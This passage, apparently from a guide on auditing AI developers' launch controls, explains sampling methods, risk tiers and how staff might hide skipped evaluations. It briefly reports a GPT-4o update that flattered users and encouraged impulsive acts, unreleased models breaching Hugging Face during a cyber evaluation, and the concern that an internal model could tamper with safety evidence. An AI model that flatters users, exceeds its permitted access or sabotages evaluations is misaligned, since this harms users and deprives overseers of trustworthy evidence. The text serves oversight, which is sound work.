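An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value, because the auditor draws only one sample. Suppose the only deviation was in one frontier launch with a weight of 100, and the auditor estimates the total weight affected from ten random launches out of 60. Each tested launch represents six, so the auditor multiplies the affected weight in the sample by six. The estimate would average 100 over many samples, but five times out of six the sample misses the deviation and the estimate is 0. Otherwise it is 600, which is more than the weight of all 60 launches combined.

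Random selection is also hard to predict. If staff know that auditors look only at frontier launches, they can neglect the other 56 without an audit catching it. With a random sample of ten, every launch has a one in six chance of being audited, and nobody knows in advance which ones to tidy up. That may be enough to keep people careful on minor launches. It is less reassuring for a frontier launch, where a team under pressure to skip a step would have a five in six chance of not being audited.

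Random selection also protects the auditor from bad assumptions about where the risk lies. The company usually assigns its launches to tiers, but a launch in the wrong tier is as likely to be selected as any other. Serious gaps can appear in routine work, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor who ranked launches by model capability would have had little reason to start with contractors' chats.

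Random sampling works best on large groups of similar launches. A company might release thousands of small revisions a year, all through the same automated checks. If 59 randomly chosen revisions all pass an audit, the upper limit on the failure rate is the same 5 per cent whether there were 2,000 revisions or 20,000. Because no single revision matters much, auditors don't need to decide which ones matter most.

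The mistake in the invented case may therefore be treating 60 unlike launches as one population, which the auditor did before drawing any random numbers. Financial auditors routinely avoid this. All seven firms in the FRC's review let their teams pick out and test key items, such as the largest transactions, before sampling from the rest. The PCAOB also lets auditors divide the items they sample into similar groups, for example by the nature of the controls over them.

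## Sorting launches into risk tiers

Sorting launches into tiers before choosing which ones to test helps only if the tiers reflect risk. The hypothetical developer sorted its 60 launches mainly by how capable each model was. Capability is a sensible start, but it leaves out factors such as how many people can use a model and whether the developer has loosened its filters. The developer also has an incentive to choose lower tiers, because a higher tier means more work before launch.

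### Facts that can raise a launch's tier

The most obvious basis for sorting launches is how each model scored against its developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it by giving someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. A model's tier can therefore become outdated even if the model hasn't changed.

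Another factor is how much the model has gained since the last one that went through full testing. Suppose five successive updates each make a model 8 per cent better on some measure. None looks significant next to its predecessor, but the fifth is 47 per cent better than the last fully tested model. Anthropic largely avoids this problem in its rule on separate risk analyses, because it compares a new model with every model it has already analysed in public, not just the latest. A system card, the document a company publishes about a model's tests at release, counts as such an analysis, so a superficial one could reset the baseline.

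Access also matters, since a model open to everyone has more malicious users than one open to 50 vetted customers, and its mistakes affect more people. Another factor is whether the company can undo the release. It can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but it cannot recall published weights, and anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for evaluators to try such retraining if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

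The remaining facts concern the safeguards around the model and what it is allowed to do. A company can raise the risk of an unchanged model by relaxing a filter or letting it run code unsupervised. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has developers run lighter tests before they give a model new tools, open it to new teams or use it to run significant internal operations. OpenAI likewise includes significant changes in deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, among the deployments its framework may cover. A launch list that records only new models will omit these changes, so auditors should also ask for a log of changes to safeguards and permissions.

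A model's risk tier determines how much testing it gets, but the tier depends partly on test results. OpenAI's framework covers "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but a developer can't notice an unexpected increase without testing the model. The developer can get around this by running a quick automated test on every launch before setting the final tier.

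### Combining the facts

Suppose the developer scores each launch from 1 to 3 on all six facts. One of its four frontier launches is a research agent for its own staff, built on its most capable model. One of its 44 minor launches is a small speech model with published weights.

| Fact | Research agent | Speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability against thresholds | 3 | 1 |
| Gain over the last fully tested model | 1 | 1 |
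| Breadth of access | 1 | 3 |
| Difficulty of undoing the release | 1 | 3 |
| Loosening of safeguards | 1 | 1 |
| Freedom to act with tools | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Highest | 3 | 3 |

Tiering by the average puts both launches in the middle tier, which is too low for the agent. The developer could also add three more questions on which the agent scores 1, lowering its average to 1.4, and then classify the agent as minor.

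Tiering by the highest score prevents dilution and is the better rule when one bad feature alone can cause serious harm. But it also puts the speech model in the top tier, along with every other small model whose weights the company releases. An auditor who examined the whole top tier would then spend much of their time on harmless launches.

Breadth of access and permanence only multiply the harm a model can already do. So the developer could take the highest score but count those two factors only for models that score at least 2 on capability. The agent then stays in the top tier and the speech model drops to the minor one, which is where the developer first put each of them. This version depends heavily on the capability score, though, and can miss harms that the capability tests don't cover.

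### Where laws and companies draw the line

Lawmakers have mostly sorted models by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train them. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

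A compute figure is easy to check and hard to dispute. Brundage and colleagues accept that an imperfect proxy like this can be easier to administer and more predictable for companies, but they object that it measures an input. The early rules concentrated on pre-training, the first and longest stage of training on large amounts of text. Two other uses of compute have since become more important: reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good answers, and running the model while it works on a question. A developer could use either to make a model much more capable with little change in its pre-training figure.

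Compute is a particularly poor way to sort one company's launches. Under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its template, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run belongs to the same model's lifecycle. A new flagship and a minor revision of it six weeks later therefore fall on the same side of a compute threshold. Auditors can still use compute as a cross-check, for example by questioning a "minor" launch that used more training compute than last year's flagship.

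Companies' own policies base risk tiers mainly on capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies published by December 2025. Google DeepMind's thresholds are the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route, and Microsoft grades each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. The EU's code of practice also asks for measurable risk tiers defined by capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

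OpenAI's framework has only two thresholds, High and Critical, because the company dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025. In a separate framework for its legal duties, OpenAI uses three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. Auditors can learn little from such thresholds about how two models on the same side of them differ. If every new flagship is rated High, auditors can no longer use the label to identify which one was a major advance.

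Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, and a third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could carry out catastrophic sabotage. The fourth, for automated research, applies if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. A model well short of that fourth threshold can still be the riskiest one Anthropic launches in a year.

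Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance. A general-purpose model or system counts if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. They acknowledge that very few systems will qualify if progress slows, because last year's best score will be close to this year's, and that many will if progress is fast, perhaps including a developer's cheap variants. A specialised model with dangerous abilities in one field might also score poorly on general benchmarks, so they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. Meeting any one of these would be enough to qualify.

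These lines can give different answers for the same launch. Take a small revision of a developer's newest flagship, with almost no gain in ability:

| Dividing line | Treatment of the small revision |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ operations | Covered, as part of the flagship's lifecycle |
| California, 10²⁶ operations | A frontier model if the flagship is one |
| OpenAI's framework | Usually no new safeguards work, unless capability jumps unexpectedly |
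| Anthropic's policy | No separate risk analysis |
| Brundage and colleagues | Frontier, because it performs like the flagship |

The laws and the performance definition identify which models deserve any attention and help determine which developers face legal duties, including outside audits in some places. The company policies are closer to what an auditor needs to sort launches, because they take into account what has changed since the last assessment.

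### Whether the most capable public release is the riskiest

Two incidents at OpenAI show what could go wrong if an auditor short of time skips the scoring and puts the strongest public models in the top tier.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The following week, OpenAI wrote that the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was less capable than o3, which OpenAI had released nine days before the update, but it was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week.

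According to the same account, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the launch because its other tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. The account mentions no skipped steps. The flaw was in the design of the tests, so an auditor checking whether staff had followed the launch procedure might well have found no deviation.

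The adjusted scoring rule above would also have missed this update. The update would probably have scored 1 on capability, since OpenAI's thresholds concern things like weapons and cyberattacks, and the rule would then have ignored the size of the audience. Using the highest score without the adjustment would have put the update in the top tier. Which rule is better depends on whether the audit covers only catastrophic harm or also lesser harm to very large numbers of people.

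The other incident involved models that OpenAI had not yet released. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was evaluating their cyber capabilities. A list of launches, however well sorted, may not include models still under evaluation. An auditor who wanted to cover this risk would need a second list, of evaluations and training runs in which models could use tools.

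OpenAI's ranking of risks seems to have had a similar gap. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every use of models with tools. It now requires monitoring for all evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above a set level of capability. It also paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

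Two incidents that became public cannot show how often the strongest public model is the riskiest launch. The Hugging Face breach supports the assumption that more capable models are riskier, since it took very capable models to carry out. The assumption that the riskiest model is a public one is weaker.

### The argument about internal deployment

Some safety researchers argue that most of the risk from advanced AI comes from models that companies use internally. A company's staff may use a model for weeks or months before customers can, and someone could steal it or it could misbehave before any check tied to public release takes place. The best internal model may also be much more capable than anything on sale. Tying safety checks to public launches also leads people to think of unreleased models as safe.

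Anthropic's policy gives a more specific reason for concern. Unlike a customer's chatbot, a model that does much of a company's research could influence how the company trains its successors, and could tamper with the evidence used to judge whether they are safe.

The main reply is that the answer depends on the kind of harm. Misuse requires a malicious user, and a company's staff are few, vetted and easier to watch than the public. OpenAI's framework reflects this by requiring safeguards against misuse before a model with High biological capability is deployed externally. A model with High cyber capability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour when the company uses it internally on a large scale. Mass exposure, as with GPT-4o, requires a mass audience, and a company that gives staff access to a hosted copy can still recall the model's weights.

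This reply seems right for misuse today, but it gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic expects that once AI can automate research, a developer will have to be able to show that even insiders with the highest access, including its chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The reply also does little to address theft or a model acting on its own.

Auditors can list a model's first use by staff and its public release as two launches, each with its own date and tier, without working out what share of the total risk is internal. They can then check whether the controls for the internal launch ran before staff got access. This fits OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, which separates the company's safeguards into containment during research, alignment testing and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment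 for external deployment. An audit of launches would still miss some decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, which may be long before anyone uses the finished model.

### Who assigns the tier

The developer knows its models best, so in practice it assigns the tiers. But a high tier can subject the developer to a full evaluation, outside testers, a published report and a later launch date. Even when everyone acts in good faith, staff under deadline pressure will tend to find the argument for the lower tier more convincing.

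GPT-4.1 shows how much can depend on whether a developer calls a model "frontier". OpenAI released it to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be none because it was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI promised to publish its safety findings "with each frontier model release". The company had advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, which had a system card, and reported that it solved 55 per cent of the tasks in a software engineering benchmark, compared with 33 per cent for GPT-4o. When the model reached ChatGPT a month later, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, defended the decision not to publish a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 added no new ways of interacting and was no more intelligent than o3. Both comparisons are fair, but the one with GPT-4o suggests a higher risk tier than the one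 with o3, and OpenAI chose which to use. This does not show that GPT-4.1 was dangerous.

Anthropic's rule on outside review has a similar weakness. The company must commission a full external review of a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition, and the second depends on the judgment of its executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Still, the trust can request a review on its own initiative, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and an outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

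Judging whether a model has crossed a risk threshold is getting harder. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that the extra scrutiny would not depend on that judgment alone. OpenAI has likewise treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. An auditor should check whether a developer puts doubtful cases in the higher tier, and look for any that it put in the lower one.

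It also matters who makes the decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The staff who supply the evidence can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes. For each launch, an auditor can ask who signed the tier decision and whether that person had the authority and expertise to make it.

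Tier assignment is therefore itself a launch control, and arguably the first one to test. If staff skip an evaluation, the auditor can find the gap by examining that launch. If they file a frontier launch as minor, the model gets a lighter evaluation, no missed step appears in the records, and an auditor who concentrates on the top tier never opens the file. The auditor could examine all four launches listed as frontier and report complete coverage, even though a fifth had been filed as minor.

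The invented developer has 60 such decisions. To test the design of the tiering process, the auditor asks whether the criteria are in writing, whether they cover internal use and changes to safeguards, and whether someone outside the product team makes the final decision. To test its operation, the auditor checks for a record of each decision, with reasons, dated before the launch. The auditor can also redo the decisions, ideally with a colleague assigning tiers from the evaluation scores, access list and tool permissions without seeing the company's answers. At two hours each, redoing all 60 would take 15 of the 100 working days in the earlier example.

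Disagreements between the two sets of tiers need an explanation, especially when the company's tier is lower. The auditor should also check late downgrades and scores that cluster just below a threshold. Thresholds can change too, as when Anthropic revised its definition of novel chemical and biological weapons capability in May 2026. The auditor should judge an old decision by the thresholds in force on the launch date, but also check whether a revision has moved any kind of launch into a lower tier.

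Redoing the decisions will not catch every error, because the company's evaluation scores and access lists may be wrong. This is one reason to examine some minor-tier launches in full, even when their paperwork is in order.

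## Sampling each tier separately

In stratified sampling, auditors draw a separate random sample from each risk tier. They decide beforehand how many launches to test in each tier, so testing the four frontier launches no longer depends on chance. The results still support a conclusion about all 60 launches, as long as the auditors test some in every tier.

### Selecting launches and projecting the results

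Suppose the auditor has time to test 32 launches and decides to test all 4 frontier launches, 8 of the 12 substantial updates and 20 of the 44 minor launches. The auditor splits the launch list by tier, numbers the substantial updates and the minor launches separately, and has a computer draw the sample from each group at random.

Each sample supports a conclusion about its own tier only. That is the rule in IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish audit regulator's version of an international standard. To reach a conclusion about the whole list, the auditor projects each tier separately and adds the results:

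estimated deviations = sum over the tiers of (N ÷ n) × d

Here N is the number of launches in the tier, n the number tested and d the number of deviations found. Each tested minor launch represents 44 ÷ 20 = 2.2 launches, each tested substantial update represents 1.5, and each frontier launch represents only itself.

If the auditor finds one deviation at a frontier launch and one at a minor launch, the estimate is 1 + 2.2 = 3.2 deviations, or 5.3 per cent of the 60. If both are at minor launches, the estimate is 2 × 2.2 = 4.4, or 7.3 per cent. Dividing two deviations by 32 tests would give 6.3 per cent in both cases, which is wrong because the plan tests frontier launches more often than minor ones. The PCAOB has auditors treat monetary errors the same way, by projecting the errors in each group separately, summing the projections, and adding any errors from items they examined in full.

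The auditor can also test some tiers in more depth than others, as long as every sampled launch within a tier gets the same test. With the 100 days in the earlier example, the auditor could spend 10 days on each frontier launch, 3 on each sampled substantial update and 1.8 on each sampled minor launch.

### Dividing the tests among the tiers

The precision of the estimate depends on how the auditor divides the tests. Its variance, which measures how much the estimate would differ from one possible sample to another, is:

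variance = sum over the tiers of N² × S² × (1/n − 1/N)

S is the standard deviation within the tier, a measure of how much its launches differ from one another. When the auditor tests every launch in a tier, n equals N and that tier adds nothing to the variance.

One more test in a tier reduces its term by roughly N²S²/n². In the best division, an extra test would be worth the same in every tier, which happens when n is proportional to N × S. This is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934:

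tests in a tier = total tests × (N × S for that tier) ÷ (sum of N × S over all tiers)

For a yes-or-no property that fails at rate p, S is approximately √(p(1 − p)). If the auditor expects the same rate in every tier, S cancels out and the tests are allocated in proportion to tier size, with about 2 for frontier launches, 6 for substantial updates and 24 for minor launches. If the auditor instead tests all four frontier launches and expects deviations at 10 per cent of substantial updates and 4 per cent of minor launches, N × S is 12 × 0.30 = 3.6 for the updates and 44 × 0.196 = 8.6 for the minor launches, so the remaining 28 tests divide into 8 and 20.

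The auditor has to guess these rates before testing anything, and a guess of zero would give a tier no tests. Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, when planning how many pairs of personal records people should check for duplicates. They kept the assumed rate for each group between 5 and 95 per cent.

So far, a deviation has counted the same in every tier. To estimate the harm weight affected by deviations instead, the auditor has to multiply S by the weight of a launch in that tier. With the earlier invented weights of 100, 5 and 0.1 and the same expected rate in every tier, N × S is proportional to 400, 60 and 4.4. Out of 32 tests, the formula allocates 27.6 to the frontier tier, which has only four launches.

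The usual remedy is to test that tier completely and apply the formula again to the others. The formula then assigns 26.1 of the remaining 28 tests to the substantial updates and 1.9 to the minor launches. Since there are only 12 substantial updates, the auditor tests all of them too, and the other 16 tests go to minor launches. Survey statisticians had long used this procedure before *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak, 2021) proved that it gives the lowest variance possible for a fixed number of tests.

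The 4 + 12 + 16 division doesn't depend much on the exact weights. The flattest weights considered earlier, 10, 3 and 1, give the same division. Weights matter more when the auditor has less time. With 20 tests, the steep weights give 4 + 12 + 4 and the flattest ones give 4 + 7 + 9.

With only 10 tests, the steep weights give 4 frontier launches, 5.6 substantial updates and 0.4 of a minor launch, which rounds to 4 + 6 + 0. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) warns that rounding can make a division less than optimal. Rounding made practically no difference in the large populations that Wesołowski and colleagues simulated, but here it would leave the 44 minor launches with no chance of selection, so the auditor could not project the results to them. An auditor who wants a conclusion about the whole list should therefore set a minimum for every tier before using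 the formula.

Auditors can also start from the precision they want in each tier. Lam and colleagues set margins of error of 3 percentage points for the pairs most likely to be duplicates and 7 for the least likely, then widened all the margins by the same factor to fit a budget. In their test on about 478,000 pairs, cutting the share that people reviewed from 23 to 7 per cent roughly doubled the overall error. Accuracy largely held up for the most likely duplicates and fell most in the middle groups.

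### Three plans that each test 32 launches

Suppose the auditor tests 32 launches and finds no deviations. What the auditor can conclude depends on how the auditor chose the launches. The comparison below uses 90 per cent confidence, so the auditor rules out a given number of deviations if, with that many, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 10 per cent.

A simple random sample leaves 28 of the 60 launches untested. If the sample contains no deviations, the hypergeometric formula gives the chance that all the deviations are among those 28. This chance is 28/60 × 27/59 = 21 per cent for two deviations and 21 per cent × 26/58 = 9.6 per cent for three. The auditor can therefore say with 90 per cent confidence that the control failed at no more than 2 of the 60 launches. But the sample has only a 7 per cent chance of including all four frontier launches.

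With the 4 + 8 + 20 plan, any deviation must be among the 4 untested substantial updates or the 24 untested minor launches. The auditor draws the two samples independently, so the chance of missing everything is the chance of missing the deviations in one tier multiplied by the chance of missing those in the other. It depends on how the deviations divide between the tiers:

| Deviations at substantial updates | Deviations at minor launches | Chance that both samples are clean |
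|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 24/44 × 23/43 × 22/42 = 15.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 4/12 × 24/44 × 23/43 = 9.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 4/12 × 3/11 × 24/44 = 5.0% |
| 3 | 0 | 4/12 × 3/11 × 2/10 = 1.8% |
| 0 | 4 | 24/44 × 23/43 × 22/42 × 21/41 = 7.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 4/12 × 24/44 × 23/43 × 22/42 = 5.1% |

The auditor does not know how the deviations are divided between the tiers, so has to allow for the division that is hardest to detect. If there were three deviations, all at minor launches, the sample would have a 15.3 per cent chance of missing them all, so the auditor cannot rule out three. Four deviations would have at most a 7.8 per cent chance of being missed, however they were divided. A clean result therefore supports the claim "at most 3 in 60". This is the method of Wendell and Schmee (1996). *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, a chapter with accompanying computer code, explains it and two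 alternatives.

The 4 + 12 + 16 plan tests every launch except 28 of the 44 minor ones. If four minor launches had deviations, the chance of missing all four would be 28/44 × 27/43 × 26/42 × 25/41 = 15.1 per cent. With five, it would be 9.0 per cent. If the tests find no deviations, the auditor can therefore say with at least 90 per cent confidence that there were at most four, all at minor launches.

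The simple random sample looks best if the auditor compares the plans by number of deviations. To compare them by harm, the auditor lists every possible split of deviations across the tiers, removes those the clean result rules out, and takes the remaining split with the most weight. The weights of all 60 launches add up to 464.4.

After a simple random sample, both undetected deviations could be at frontier launches, for a total weight of 200. Under the 4 + 8 + 20 plan, the heaviest combination not ruled out is one substantial update and one minor launch, which weigh 5.1 together. Two substantial updates would weigh 10, but they are ruled out because the chance of missing both is only 9.1 per cent. Under the 4 + 12 + 16 plan, the heaviest combination not ruled out is four minor launches, which weigh 0.4 together.

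| Plan, all 32 tests clean | Chance of testing all four frontier launches | Most deviations in 60 | Largest share of harm weight in undetected deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of 32 | 7% | 2 | 43% |
| 4 + 8 + 20 | 100% | 3 | 1.1% |
| 4 + 12 + 16 | 100% | 4, all minor | 0.1% |

By accepting one more possible deviation in 60, the auditor reduces the harm weight that could be affected from 43 per cent to about 1 per cent. That is a very good trade if the tiers and weights are right. With the flattest weights, the three plans' limits on affected harm weight are 17, 3.3 and 3.3 per cent, so stratifying still helps a lot, but testing the last four substantial updates no longer lowers the limit. At 95 per cent confidence and with the original weights, the plans' upper limits are 3, 4 and 6 deviations, and 65, 2.2 and 0.1 per cent of the harm weight.

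Stratification doesn't reduce the sample size here if the auditor only wants to count deviations, although auditing standards present it as a way to do so. Even a sample divided in proportion to the size of the tiers (2 + 6 + 24) can only support a conclusion of at most 3 deviations, compared with at most 2 for the simple random sample. Stratification reduces the sample size when items in different groups differ greatly, as invoices do in value and launches do in harm weight.

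A single deviation weakens the claims considerably, and how much depends on its tier. Under the 4 + 8 + 20 plan, one deviation at a substantial update raises the limit from 3 in 60 to 4 in 60, while one at a minor launch raises it to 6 in 60 because each tested minor launch represents more untested ones.

Inspectors in other fields also plan for the division of errors between groups that is hardest to detect. In Colorado, counties with about 98 per cent of voters can check individual ballots against the machine's reading, and the other counties can't, so election auditors have to combine the two groups. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that lets the audit stop only if there is strong enough evidence against every way that errors large enough to change the winner could be divided between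 the two groups.

Nuclear inspectors also face an opponent who may deliberately choose how to divide the diverted material among strata. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) considered a hypothetical enrichment plant whose operator diverts enough uranium to matter for a weapon. The operator's best strategy was to take about a fifth of it from cylinders of depleted uranium and the rest from enriched ones, which gave inspectors an 11.2 per cent chance of detecting the diversion. Staff at an AI developer who knew the sampling plan could similarly limit their shortcuts to minor launches, although those launches would carry little harm weight under either stratified plan.

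### Separate claims about each tier

A board may want a statement about each tier as well as one about the whole list. After a clean 4 + 8 + 20 sample, the auditor could say with 90 per cent confidence that the substantial updates contained at most one deviation and, separately, that the minor launches contained at most three. But each statement has up to a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both are right may be as low as 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent.

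To have 90 per cent confidence that both limits hold, the auditor needs about 94.9 per cent confidence in each, because 0.949 × 0.949 is about 0.90. The limits then become two substantial updates and four minor launches. The frontier tier needs no adjustment, because the auditor has tested all of it and so there is no sampling risk.

Adding the adjusted limits gives "at most 6 in 60", which is valid but much weaker than the 3 from the joint calculation because it allows for the worst case in both tiers at once, even though a clean result would then be very unlikely. In *Exact and Conservative Inference for the Average Treatment Effect in Stratified Experiments*, Li, Spertus and Stark (2025) describe a similar adjustment in clinical trials and other experiments as quick to compute but unnecessarily conservative. They also warn that the Wendell–Schmee calculation becomes impractical with more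 than about three groups. It is easy for three tiers and 60 launches, but a developer with thousands of releases in ten tiers would need one of the faster methods.

Claims about small tiers require testing most or all of their launches. Suppose the board wants 90 per cent confidence, for each tier separately, that the deviation rate is no higher than 5 per cent. The 12 substantial updates could then contain no deviations, since one would be a rate of 8.3 per cent. The auditor would have to test 11 of them, all 4 frontier launches and 24 of the 44 minor launches, 39 in total. The same claim about the whole list would take a simple random sample of only 26.

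Testing the twelfth substantial update as well is worth the effort because it removes the sampling risk from that tier. That risk then remains only for the minor launches, so all three claims hold jointly at 90 per cent confidence with 40 tests.

### Using the minor tier to find misfiled launches

The limits on harm assume that the 44 launches listed as minor really are minor. Suppose one of them was a frontier launch with a weight of 100, and staff skipped its evaluation. The total weight would rise to 564.3, and that one deviation would account for 18 per cent of it. A reported limit of 0.1 per cent would be far too low, even if the auditor had made every calculation correctly.

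The auditor can also use the sample of minor launches to check whether the company assigned the right tiers. For each launch, the auditor tests the launch control, then works out the tier again from original evidence instead of the company's scores and access lists. The auditor could rerun a quick capability test, look up who actually had access, and check which tools the model could use.

A sample of 20 of the 44 launches has a 45 per cent chance of including any particular misfiled launch, and an 85 per cent chance of including at least one if three are misfiled. For a sample of 16, the chances are 36 per cent and 75 per cent. If the auditor finds no misfiled launch, they can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that at most 3 of the 44 are misfiled after a sample of 20, or at most 4 after a sample of 16.

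If the sample of 20 contains one misfiled launch, the auditor should do more work, because up to six of the 44 could be misfiled. IAASA suggests that when errors share a feature, auditors may identify every item with that feature and extend their tests to them. For example, if the company had scored an internal agent as a chatbot, the auditor would check every minor launch with tool access. Since only 24 minor launches remain, it may be simpler to check the tier of each one.

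In the projection, a misfiled launch found by sampling the minor tier still represents 2.2 launches on that list, because that is how the auditor selected it. This holds even though the launch belongs in the frontier tier, where each launch represents only itself.

The US Internal Revenue Service had the same problem with its yearly sample of about 85,000 corporate tax returns. The chance of selection ranged from 0.33 per cent for the smallest companies to 100 per cent for the largest. About 3.5 per cent of the sampled returns were in the wrong group. More than three-quarters of these mistakes came from confusing dollars with cents during data entry, which changed a company's apparent size a hundredfold.

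Mulrow and Woodburn, in *An Investigation of Stratification Errors*, used a simulation to compare ways of handling returns placed in the wrong group. Correcting the figures but leaving each return in its original group gave the least biased estimates overall. Moving the returns to their correct groups, and adjusting the group sizes only for the errors seen in the sample, produced errors of almost 80 per cent in the groups of largest companies. The results were preliminary and covered only bias. The mistakes they studied were also accidental, whereas a developer's misfilings may well tend towards the lower tier.

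Keeping a misfiled launch in its original group can still produce an unstable estimate. If staff had skipped that launch's evaluation, the launch would add 2.2 × 100 = 220 to the estimated harm weight, nearly half the original total for all 60 launches. Business survey statisticians call such items "stratum jumpers". Xu, Landsman and Graubard (2021), in *Estimation of domain means from business surveys*, warn that they can skew estimates, especially for groups with few observations. An auditor who finds one should report the launch by name and check the rest of the tier, since the board would learn very little from a projection based on a single case.

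The choice between the two stratified plans therefore depends partly on how much the auditor trusts the tiers. The 4 + 12 + 16 plan gives the tighter limit on harm if the company has put every launch in the right tier. If the company's product teams assign the tiers, or the auditor has already found late downgrades, auditing four more minor launches, as in the 4 + 8 + 20 plan, is probably more useful than auditing four more substantial updates.

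## Choosing launches by judgment

Each plan so far has chosen at least some launches at random. Auditors can also pick launches that look worth examining, for example because the model is very capable or the approval is dated after the release. The PCAOB calls this selecting specific items. It is often the quickest way to find a fault, but auditors who rely on it can't make statistical estimates about the launches they didn't pick.

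### Why auditors cannot project the results

In paragraph .27 of *AS 1105*, the PCAOB rules out projecting the results of such tests to the entire population.

For example, suppose the invented developer's auditor tests the dangerous-capability evaluation at the 16 highest-risk launches (the 4 frontier launches and the 12 substantial updates) and finds no deviations. The 44 minor launches had no chance of selection. If staff had skipped the evaluation at all of them, the auditor would have seen the same 16 clean results. The control could therefore have failed at anything from 0 to 44 of the 60 launches, or 0 to 73 per cent, and accepting a lower confidence level does not narrow that range. The formula for projecting separately sampled tiers also fails here, because it counts each deviation in a tier N ÷ n times, which for the minor tier would be 44 ÷ 0.

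A random sample of 16 takes the same number of tests. If those tests found no failures, the auditor could say with 90 per cent confidence that the control failed at no more than six of the 60 launches.

A control that held at the riskiest launches may not have held at the easy ones. People tend to be most careful where they expect scrutiny, and minor launches may go through a shorter procedure run by other staff. Sometimes it is fair to guess that the control held at the easy launches too, for instance if one team runs the same script every time. The auditor can offer that guess, labelled as a guess and backed by other evidence such as a walkthrough, but cannot calculate a margin of error for it from the 16 tests.

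The gap looks smaller if the auditor counts harm instead of launches. With the invented weights of 100, 5 and 0.1, the 44 untested launches carry about 1 per cent of the total harm, which the auditor can calculate without probability theory. With the flattest weights, they carry 37 per cent. Both figures assume that the tiers are right.

Projection also misleads when the auditor does find deviations. Suppose the control failed at three of the 60 launches, and two of those three were among ten the developer had rushed. An auditor who tests only those ten finds a deviation rate of 20 per cent. Projecting that rate to all 60 launches gives 12 deviations, four times the true number.

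### What the tests do establish

The same ten tests are good at finding faults. A random sample of ten would have had a 43 per cent chance of including at least one of the three deviations, whereas the auditor who went straight to the rushed launches found two. If rushing had nothing to do with the deviations, testing the rushed launches would have been about as good as testing ten at random. So when the only aim is to find faults, a useless hunch does little harm. A hunch that leads the auditor away from the faults does more, and that can happen when staff know which launches the auditor tends to test.

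When an auditor tests a selected launch, the findings about that launch carry no sampling risk, although the test itself may still be weak. A single launch released without evaluation also disproves a claim that the company always evaluates its models before release, even if the auditor did not choose that launch at random.

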